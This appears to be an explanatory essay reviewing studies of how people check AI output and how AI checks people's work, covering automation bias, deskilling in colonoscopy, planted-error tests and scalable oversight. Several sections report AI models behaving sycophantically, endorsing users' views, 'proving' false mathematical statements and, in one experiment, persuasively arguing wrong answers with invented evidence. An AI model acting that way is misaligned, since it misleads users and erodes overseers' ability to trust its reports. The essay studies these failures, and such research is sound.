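When people see an answer before making their own judgment, it can pull their judgment towards it, whoever supplied it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Experimenters can separate anchoring from trust in machines by showing people the same wrong answer and changing only its supposed source.

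*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, which a label attributed to a person or to an AI. In a harsh example described by the technology news site Silicon Canals, ticks against four of the five parts made the work worth eight marks, but the score beside it was five, so a teacher could find the mistake by adding up the ticks.

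Teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand if they thought an AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Neither anchoring nor the effort of checking can explain the difference, because the wrong score was equally visible and the sum was the same whether the score was attributed to an AI or a human. One might have expected the opposite, since overruling a colleague is more awkward than overruling a program.

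Anchoring may still have affected both groups of teachers. It seems to affect people less when they have already committed to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25 per cent. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7 per cent rate would be higher among only those assessments where the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right.

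### Explanations that read well

People who check an AI's answer can often see its reasoning too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short moral scenario, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, Park and colleagues had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

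When reasoning contained a contradiction, 69 per cent of people reported an error, and 66 per cent did when it contained an invented detail. Only 39 per cent did when a step was missing, and 15.5 per cent reported an error in reasoning that had none. Suppose a reader with these rates sees 200 arguments, half of them sound and half with a missing step. She accepts about 85 of the sound ones and 61 of the flawed ones, so 42 per cent of the arguments she accepts are flawed, compared with 50 per cent of those she read. If the flaws were contradictions, 27 per cent of the arguments she accepts would be flawed.

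Some people may have noticed the gap but not thought of it as a "factual or logical error". Omissions still matter because Park and colleagues found them to be the most common flaw in the reasoning that six AI models produced by themselves. Models that looked for the planted flaws also missed omissions much more often than the other two kinds. To notice an omission, a reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. The flaw in the officer's draft was an omission, since the draft didn't address how the council had picked the ten junctions.

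Confident wording such as "clearly" or "without doubt" made people less likely to report an error, although it didn't change how much they agreed with the AI or said they trusted it. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors. They may have read less critically, or finding an error may have led others to reject the verdict.

Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then looked at an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

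In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They had some reason to give weight to the sources, because the AI was right 93 per cent of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 66 per cent otherwise. But the study can't show that the citations changed anyone's mind, because a doctor already drawn to the AI's answer may have judged its sources more kindly.

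More explanation doesn't reliably help people tell good AI advice from bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with displays of increasing detail. From one display to a more detailed one, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 68 to 77 per cent, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 44 to 35 per cent.

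### Checking takes work

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. A route through a maze, for example, is hard to find but easy to check. A diagnosis may be nearly as hard to check as to make, so a doctor saves little time by using the AI unless she skips part of the check.

Some people can't check AI output at all. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports on focus groups with software engineering students, several of whom kept using AI output they couldn't fully process, although they knew it might be wrong. Some also used AI to do the checking, and found that the models "kept giving similar answers". Models often make the same errors, so this agreement was weak evidence that the answers were right.

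People who make the effort to check AI answers can still be misled. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studies scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one of its experiments, people read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, would produce this result, because someone who searches the web for support for a false claim can often find some.

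Time pressure may matter less than expected. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it didn't make experts abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon them under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

### An AI that is right most of the time

Recchia and colleagues told people in their experiments that the model was right most of the time, but not always. In the experiment with 192 people, each question had two possible answers, and the model got 75 per cent right. Half the people read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Either the gain on that quarter of the questions was too small to show up in the total, or people lost about as much accuracy by doubting the model when it was right.

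This trade-off gets worse as errors become rarer. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a reader catches errors at the rate at which people noticed contradictions in the study by Park and colleagues. She catches about 14 of the 20, but she also objects to about 152 of the 980 right answers, so more than nine in ten of her objections are mistaken. If she finds this out, she has good reason to object less often, and then she will miss more errors. Some of what looks like laziness in people who check a good AI may be a reasonable response to how often their objections turn out to be mistaken.

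To respond in this way, she has to learn which of her objections were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people can't learn this. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

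When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later adopted the helpful AI's answer 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful AI's answer 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they adopted the helpful AI's answer 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful AI's 48 per cent, even after four conversations in which the unhelpful AI was wrong every time.

Even feedback didn't always stop people from trusting an unreliable AI. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question that the person had been unsure of. The unhelpful AI persuaded 61 per cent of people, even though feedback had pointed out its four previous errors in a row. They rated it as often wrong, so they knew its record but couldn't see the flaw in its current argument. In the same experiment, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for false answers as for true ones. These figures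 are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary assistant, because Jones and colleagues told the AI to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make things up.

### Doctors given bad advice

Doctors know more about their questions than most of the people in these experiments, and their mistakes can do more harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

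*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which one group of physicians had sound ChatGPT recommendations for six cases and another had recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT. Across all six cases, the group with sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for the group with planted errors. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 per cent and 76.1 per cent of cases, respectively. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large. Because no group worked without the AI, the trial can't separate the harm from bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

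*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians, in which half the recommendations again had errors. Cues about ChatGPT's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points, so physicians could catch at least some of the errors when they had a hint about where to look.

Experience gives partial protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment on reading mammograms. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so they still misread more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

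### Does the skill fade?

If doctors learn to catch errors through years of working alone, they might slowly lose that ability when they use AI regularly. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. When the system misses an adenoma, only the doctor can catch it, so doctors who became worse at finding adenomas unaided would also catch a smaller share of those the AI misses.

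In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

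Zhou, a gastroenterologist, points out that the patients before and after differed in sex and in how many were sedated. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences, but others may remain. They didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

After the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations that used it, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier, although most trials have found that such systems raise detection. The drop is hard to explain by a loss of skill alone. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

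Later work has not found the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using the AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more while using the AI, but their results afterwards were not clearly better or worse than before they used it.

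The Norwegian results still don't rule out a fall of up to about a quarter in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp. The estimated fall in Poland was 31 per cent, though that was for adenomas. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without AI also held steady over three years in a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Doctors there had plenty of practice without AI, so the result is weak evidence about people who always work with it.

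Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That assessment still seems right for loss of skill, but the evidence that wrong AI advice misleads people in the moment is much stronger.

### People who know something the AI doesn't

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Researchers call this result complementarity, and it gave some hope that people could oversee models with more knowledge than their own. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that part of the original gain came from people simply answering the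 questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

Suppose each question has four options, and a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of them and guesses the rest. Alone, she gets 40 per cent right. The model gets 75 per cent right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she answers the questions she knows and uses the model's answers for the rest, she gets all of the first 20 per cent and three quarters of the remaining 80 per cent, for a total of 80 per cent. She beats the model without finding a flaw in anything it wrote. This advantage shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions she knows.

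A person's corrections to AI work can be useful, even if only for a time. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that, in X-ray experiments run jointly by a person and several AI agents, the person detected 12 per cent of the agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26 per cent in a third. The agents often diagnosed problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person noticed, for instance, that the agents had calculated orientations from data with no valid peaks.

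Specialists sometimes resist wrong advice very well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of those 120 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The AI was wrong about 2 per cent of the time and therefore did little damage, though some of the other 108 may have been cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

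*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some evidence from ordinary practice. In the trial it reports, physicians' notes were statistically indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. A few could still have adopted a wrong assessment without the comparison detecting it.

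### Turning down good advice

People also reject advice that is right. Across the whole experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI when it was right in 20.8 per cent of all trials and when it was wrong in 9.7 per cent. Most of the advice they rejected was right because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they rejected about 28 per cent of the right advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. But even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the AI.

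A high catch rate can therefore be a sign of stubbornness. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts doing an art task with participants doing a professional dermatology task. Misleading AI lowered accuracy from 51 to 34 per cent in art and from 51 to 44 per cent in dermatology. The table also includes the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues.

| Group | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Took the AI's right answer when their own was wrong |
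|---|---|---|
| Art task, non-experts | 67% | 31% |
| Dermatology task, professional | 85% | 10% |
| Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues | 65% | 64% |

Participants in the professional task were the hardest to mislead and also the hardest to correct. The table can't rank the groups by skill because the tasks and AI systems differed. Still, reading only the left-hand column would give an overly favorable impression of the second group.

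Under-reliance may also explain why access to GPT-4 did little to improve physicians' scores in one randomised trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Sánchez reports that the two groups scored 76 and 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

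People sometimes stop paying attention to an AI's alerts because too many are false. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Earlier studies had counted as many as 26 or 27 false alerts per examination, most of them brief. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while mid-career doctors learned to ignore the false ones. Most late-career doctors found the alerts so distracting that they switched the system off. Some tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved, then switched it off again.

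## How well does AI catch human errors?

An AI that checks people's work can fail by missing errors or by raising so many false alarms that people start ignoring them, as some of the Canadian doctors did with their colonoscopy alerts. To measure either failure, researchers need work whose errors they already know, so they usually plant the errors themselves.

### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, researchers take work they believe is sound, introduce one error, and see whether the checker notices it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a manuscript that reported a "2.25× speed-up" near the beginning and again in its results. The experimenters changed the first figure to 2.5 and left the second alone, so an attentive reader could find the contradiction without knowing the subject.

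The checker also reviews unaltered copies, so that researchers can count its false alarms.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers, but current models found the first batch so easily that he had to make subtler ones, partly by deleting text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) objects that inserting errors can produce mistakes that would not arise in practice. A catch rate on planted errors is therefore better for comparing checkers than for predicting what share of someone's own mistakes an AI will find.

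### Dangerous orders in medical records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct sequences of actions in a simulated medical-record system, such as looking up a patient's potassium level and then ordering the right dose. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. AI programs and scripts had produced the original sequences, but people make the same kinds of error.

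Six AI judges reviewed the correct and faulty sequences separately. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of the correct sequences, and they flagged faulty sequences no more often than correct ones if the error had left the final answer unchanged. When they also saw every action and what the record system returned, they flagged only 7 per cent of the correct sequences and caught most of the errors. Adding the AI program's stated reasons for its actions didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when a reported laboratory value contradicted the record.

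The table shows how each judge did with all of this information.

| Judge | Faulty sequences flagged | Correct sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% |

Ghafouri calculates that only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1 per cent of sequences were faulty, compared with 63 per cent if 5 per cent were faulty.

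Although MedGemma is a version of Gemma adapted to medicine, it was the only judge to miss any of the nine tenfold overdoses, and it missed four. All the judges had trouble with misreported laboratory values, catching about half of them. Ghafouri reviewed the explanations behind 40 "safe" verdicts and found that nine mentioned such an error, which someone reading only the verdicts would have missed.

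### Flawed experiments

The officer's draft contained a flaw in the design of a comparison, which is harder to spot than a wrong dose. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise such flaws. It used language models to turn experiments from published machine-learning papers into short proposals, then plant one flaw in a copy of each. Some flaws gave one method more tuning than the other, and some let a method use information it shouldn't have had. The typical edit changed only 2 per cent of the text.

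Each model compared 1,858 such pairs. It saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the sound proposal both times, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 per cent. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8 per cent of the pairs and scored 79.6 per cent on the rest. Every miss is also a false alarm, because a model that picks the flawed proposal has rejected the sound one. Counting each order separately, the two models picked the flawed proposal about 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Some older models' choices often changed with the order. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66 per cent of single comparisons, but in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs.

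The officer had only her flawed draft, with no sound version to compare it with. When the models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 scored the sound version higher than the flawed one only 68.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The stronger models sometimes chose the correct design when the designs were shown in one order and the flawed design when the order changed. In more than 86 per cent of these cases, the reasoning behind the correct choice named the planted flaw. In some wrong choices, a model accepted a flaw because it was common practice. In another case, a model chose a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak.

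On a set of hard pairs of designs, telling a model that one design in each pair contained a flaw made it more accurate. That hint was true, but giving the same hint about a sound draft may lead the model to report a flaw that isn't there.

Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that models found easy, so the models would probably score higher on a more ordinary mix of flaws. People with graduate training reviewed a sample of the pairs, and the researchers estimate from it that 86 per cent of all the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Some of the models' apparent mistakes on the rest may be reasonable disagreements.

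### Papers and proofs

Many researchers now ask an AI to review their papers before a human referee does. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed second decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100.

Given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. For each of these models, fewer than 9 per cent of its definite objections to the unaltered papers were false. (This is the share of objections that were wrong, whereas the table above gives the share of sound work that drew an objection.)

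Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini's catch rate on the astrophysics papers rose to 37.3 per cent and Opus's to 53.3 per cent, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1 per cent of the errors with the long instructions, but 11.5 to 22.7 per cent of the objections were false, depending on the model.

Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics, since a checker without the cited paper's text can rely only on its training. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, a system that retrieves and reads the cited papers. It found 46.7 per cent of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 26.7 per cent. Across all kinds of error in those papers, it found 70.6 per cent, with fewer than 9 per cent false objections.

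In the psychology papers, GPT-5.5 found 71 of Litvak's 100 errors, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. All the systems together found 93. The other seven were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's preregistration details and its statement that it reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the paper left out measures that didn't work, and no system flagged their absence. People in the study by Park and colleagues also had most trouble with omissions, so both a person and an AI may well overlook a missing step.

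Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of those that didn't match a planted error were correct.

Tests on natural errors have a similar problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests two AI verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. Even with eight runs per paper, the verifiers missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, but some of these may have pointed to real errors that the authors never noticed or announced.

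AI has found errors that careful experts missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into a language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra revealed mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases the published theorem was false as stated, because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. People checked the findings before correcting anything.

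An AI review that finds no errors is weaker evidence than one that finds an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for a mathematician and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. A specialised AI referee called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. OpenAI made both the model that wrote the draft and the reviewers that missed the errors, so the reviewers may have shared the model's blind spots.

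An AI checker can also help people find errors they would not have found alone. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, gave people research with planted errors. Those who could question an AI auditor reported the planted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and the code. The auditor could consult a complete record of the research, including every analysis and every version of the code. An AI had done the research, and few human authors keep such complete records.

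### When the checker's own answer is wrong

The officer's AI objected to a correct figure because it did the division itself and got it wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same problem in a study of 15 models, including GPT-4o. Models asked to judge a solution often worked out their own answer first and compared the two. On harder problems, their own answers were wrong more often, so they rejected correct solutions more often. The checker's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1 per cent of the wrong rejections on hard problems.

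Suppose a physics teacher has answered 100 problems, 95 of them correctly. An AI solves each problem itself, gets 80 per cent right, and objects whenever its answer differs from hers. It will object to about 19 of her right answers, and to all five wrong ones unless it makes the same mistake. She gets about 24 objections, of which five are correct. If the AI got 98 per cent of the problems right, she would get about seven objections, and five would be correct.

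The teacher can still use the 24 objections by asking the AI to point to the step where her solution fails. If it can't, she has less reason to think the mistake is hers.

Solving the problem first does have an advantage, because an AI that starts by reading a well-written solution may make the same error. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models' errors were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the checker, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake to the end. For the same reason, an expert's errors are probably harder for an AI to catch than a beginner's.

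### Proving what isn't true

A sycophantic checker confirms a belief because the person holds it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested for this by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that they asked models to prove plausible but false statements. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon, and the altered version asked the model to show that the difference was 40.

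GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 28.5 per cent of the false statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1 per cent. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 was more likely to go along with a false statement when it was less able to check it. It "proved" 20.8 per cent of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2 per cent when it couldn't.

These failures don't seem to come only from the models being bad at mathematics. When Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to do so 97.7 per cent of the time. The side it argued depended largely on the user's request. This doesn't quite show that the model could tell the statements were false, since a model with no view either way would also argue whichever side it was given.

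Later models do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) asks models to try to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 of them and said in the other 91 that it could not prove it. A model gets full marks for identifying a statement as false and two thirds for admitting that it has no proof, so a model that always admitted this would score about 66.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.4 per cent, but Kimi K3.1 Pro (64.3 per cent) and Gemini 4 Argon (54.2 per cent) scored below that level.

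Every statement in this test is false, so a model could get full marks by calling everything false. GPT-6.1 Sol evidently doesn't do this in general, because it also answered 96.5 per cent of that month's ordinary research questions correctly. A model may also be more likely to report failure when asked to "try" to prove a statement than when told to prove it.

Progress in mathematics may not carry over to the officer's question about cameras. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are more sycophantic on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer, and that they adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics.

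It also proposes a cause that doesn't require users to enjoy flattery. Suppose people mostly check the answers that surprise them. An unreliable model's answers tend to be further from the truth, so it does worse when checked and does best by shifting its answers towards what the user already expects. The officer redid the division because 43 per cent surprised her. If the AI had told her that the cameras prevented 18 crashes, she probably wouldn't have checked.

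### How much is a "yes" worth?

Suppose the officer has 200 opinions about road safety, of which half are true, and can't tell which. She asks an AI about each one, and it endorses 90 of the 100 true opinions and 80 of the 100 false ones. About 53 per cent of the 170 opinions it endorses are true, so its approval raises the probability that she is right by only three percentage points.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes sycophancy in a way that explains such numbers. With probability $\lambda$ the model repeats the user's view, and otherwise it reports its own finding. If that finding is right with probability $a$, then

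$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{true}) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)a, \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{false}) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-a)$$

The officer's AI fits this description if $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $a$ is two thirds. Without the sycophancy, its "yes" would have raised the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. A more capable but equally sycophantic model would not help her much. If $a$ were 0.9, a "yes" would raise the probability only to 57 per cent.

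Sycophancy doesn't make the AI's objections less informative, because on this account the AI disagrees with her only when it reports its own finding. It rejects 10 of her true opinions and 20 of her false ones, so an opinion it rejects has a one in three chance of being true, the same as if the AI were never sycophantic. She should therefore take its rare objections much more seriously than its frequent approval.

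She can make this correction only if she knows roughly how sycophantic the AI is. If she assumed its "yes" was not sycophantic, she would be 67 per cent sure of opinions that are true 53 per cent of the time.

### Growing surer without learning anything

The officer's mistake would get worse if she kept asking. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a person who updates her beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. After some initial evidence $d_0$, she believes each hypothesis $h$ to the degree $p(h \mid d_0)$. She names one hypothesis, $h^*$, to the AI, choosing each with a probability equal to her belief in it. The AI replies with an example, $d_1$, of what she would expect to see if $h^*$ were true. She takes it for a fair sample of the world and updates. Averaged over many people in her position, the new belief in $h$ is

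$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The sum over $h^*$ equals the denominator, so the two cancel. The remaining terms add up to the belief these people started with, so on average they learn nothing from the AI's examples.

But each person's belief does change. Suppose 100 people each think one theory is 60 per cent likely and its rival 40 per cent. About 60 of them name the first theory to the AI and about 40 name the rival. If the AI keeps supplying examples that fit the theory each person named, nearly all of them will become certain of that theory, about 60 of the first and 40 of the rival, whichever theory is true.

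Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment in which 557 people had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers are even, and the first example was 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, people stated their best guess and how confident they were, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the next example. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

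When the chatbot behaved as usual, 5.9 per cent of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people dropped out before giving a final rating when the examples were random, which may have affected the comparison, but the difference in confidence is too large for dropout to explain. The chatbot's usual behaviour had much the same effect as explicitly instructing it to confirm people's guesses. Every example that followed those instructions fitted the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without giving them false information.

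Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. The chatbot usually picks one at random and reports it truthfully, but with some probability it instead reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make it up. Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

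This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always pandered. Pandering in a tenth of the rounds was enough to make it clearly more common. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report.

The "ideal" users in these models calculate perfectly, but they falsely assume that the AI picks its evidence without regard to what they think. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated another user, who knows that the chatbot may pander and works out from its replies how often it does. She did much better, and a chatbot that pandered most of the time hardly fooled her, because the pattern was easy to detect. But when it pandered in 10 to 50 per cent of the rounds, she still became sure of the wrong answer more often than with an impartial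 chatbot.

For this user the increase has to be small. If her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she is wrong about once in every hundred times that she is 99 per cent sure. A chatbot that reported only true evidence misled her more often than one that invented evidence, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to recognise as pandering.

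## When should a person give way to the AI?

A coin dealer has 1,000 old coins to sort, half of them fakes. An AI judges 95 per cent of such coins correctly from photographs. The dealer gets 70 per cent right. Suppose their errors are independent and both are equally accurate on fakes and genuine coins. If both judge every coin, they agree on 680 and are right about 665 of them, so agreement raises the probability that the AI is right from 95 to 97.8 per cent. They disagree on the other 320, and the AI is right about 285 of those. Disagreement lowers the probability to 89.1 per cent, which still strongly favours the AI.

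The dealer sorts 950 coins correctly if she always follows the AI, and 825 if she picks a side at random whenever they disagree. On these figures she should give way every time, but philosophers disagree about whether she should also set aside her own reasons.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's orders replace people's own reasons for acting instead of being weighed with them. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in 2012. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises her view that an authority's belief in a claim gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons for or against it. I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Philosophers call this view preemption.

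Its main support is the track-record argument, also from Raz. If the dealer adopts all of the AI's verdicts, her error rate falls to 5 per cent. If she lets her own opinion count, she will sometimes overrule the AI, and she will usually be wrong to do so.

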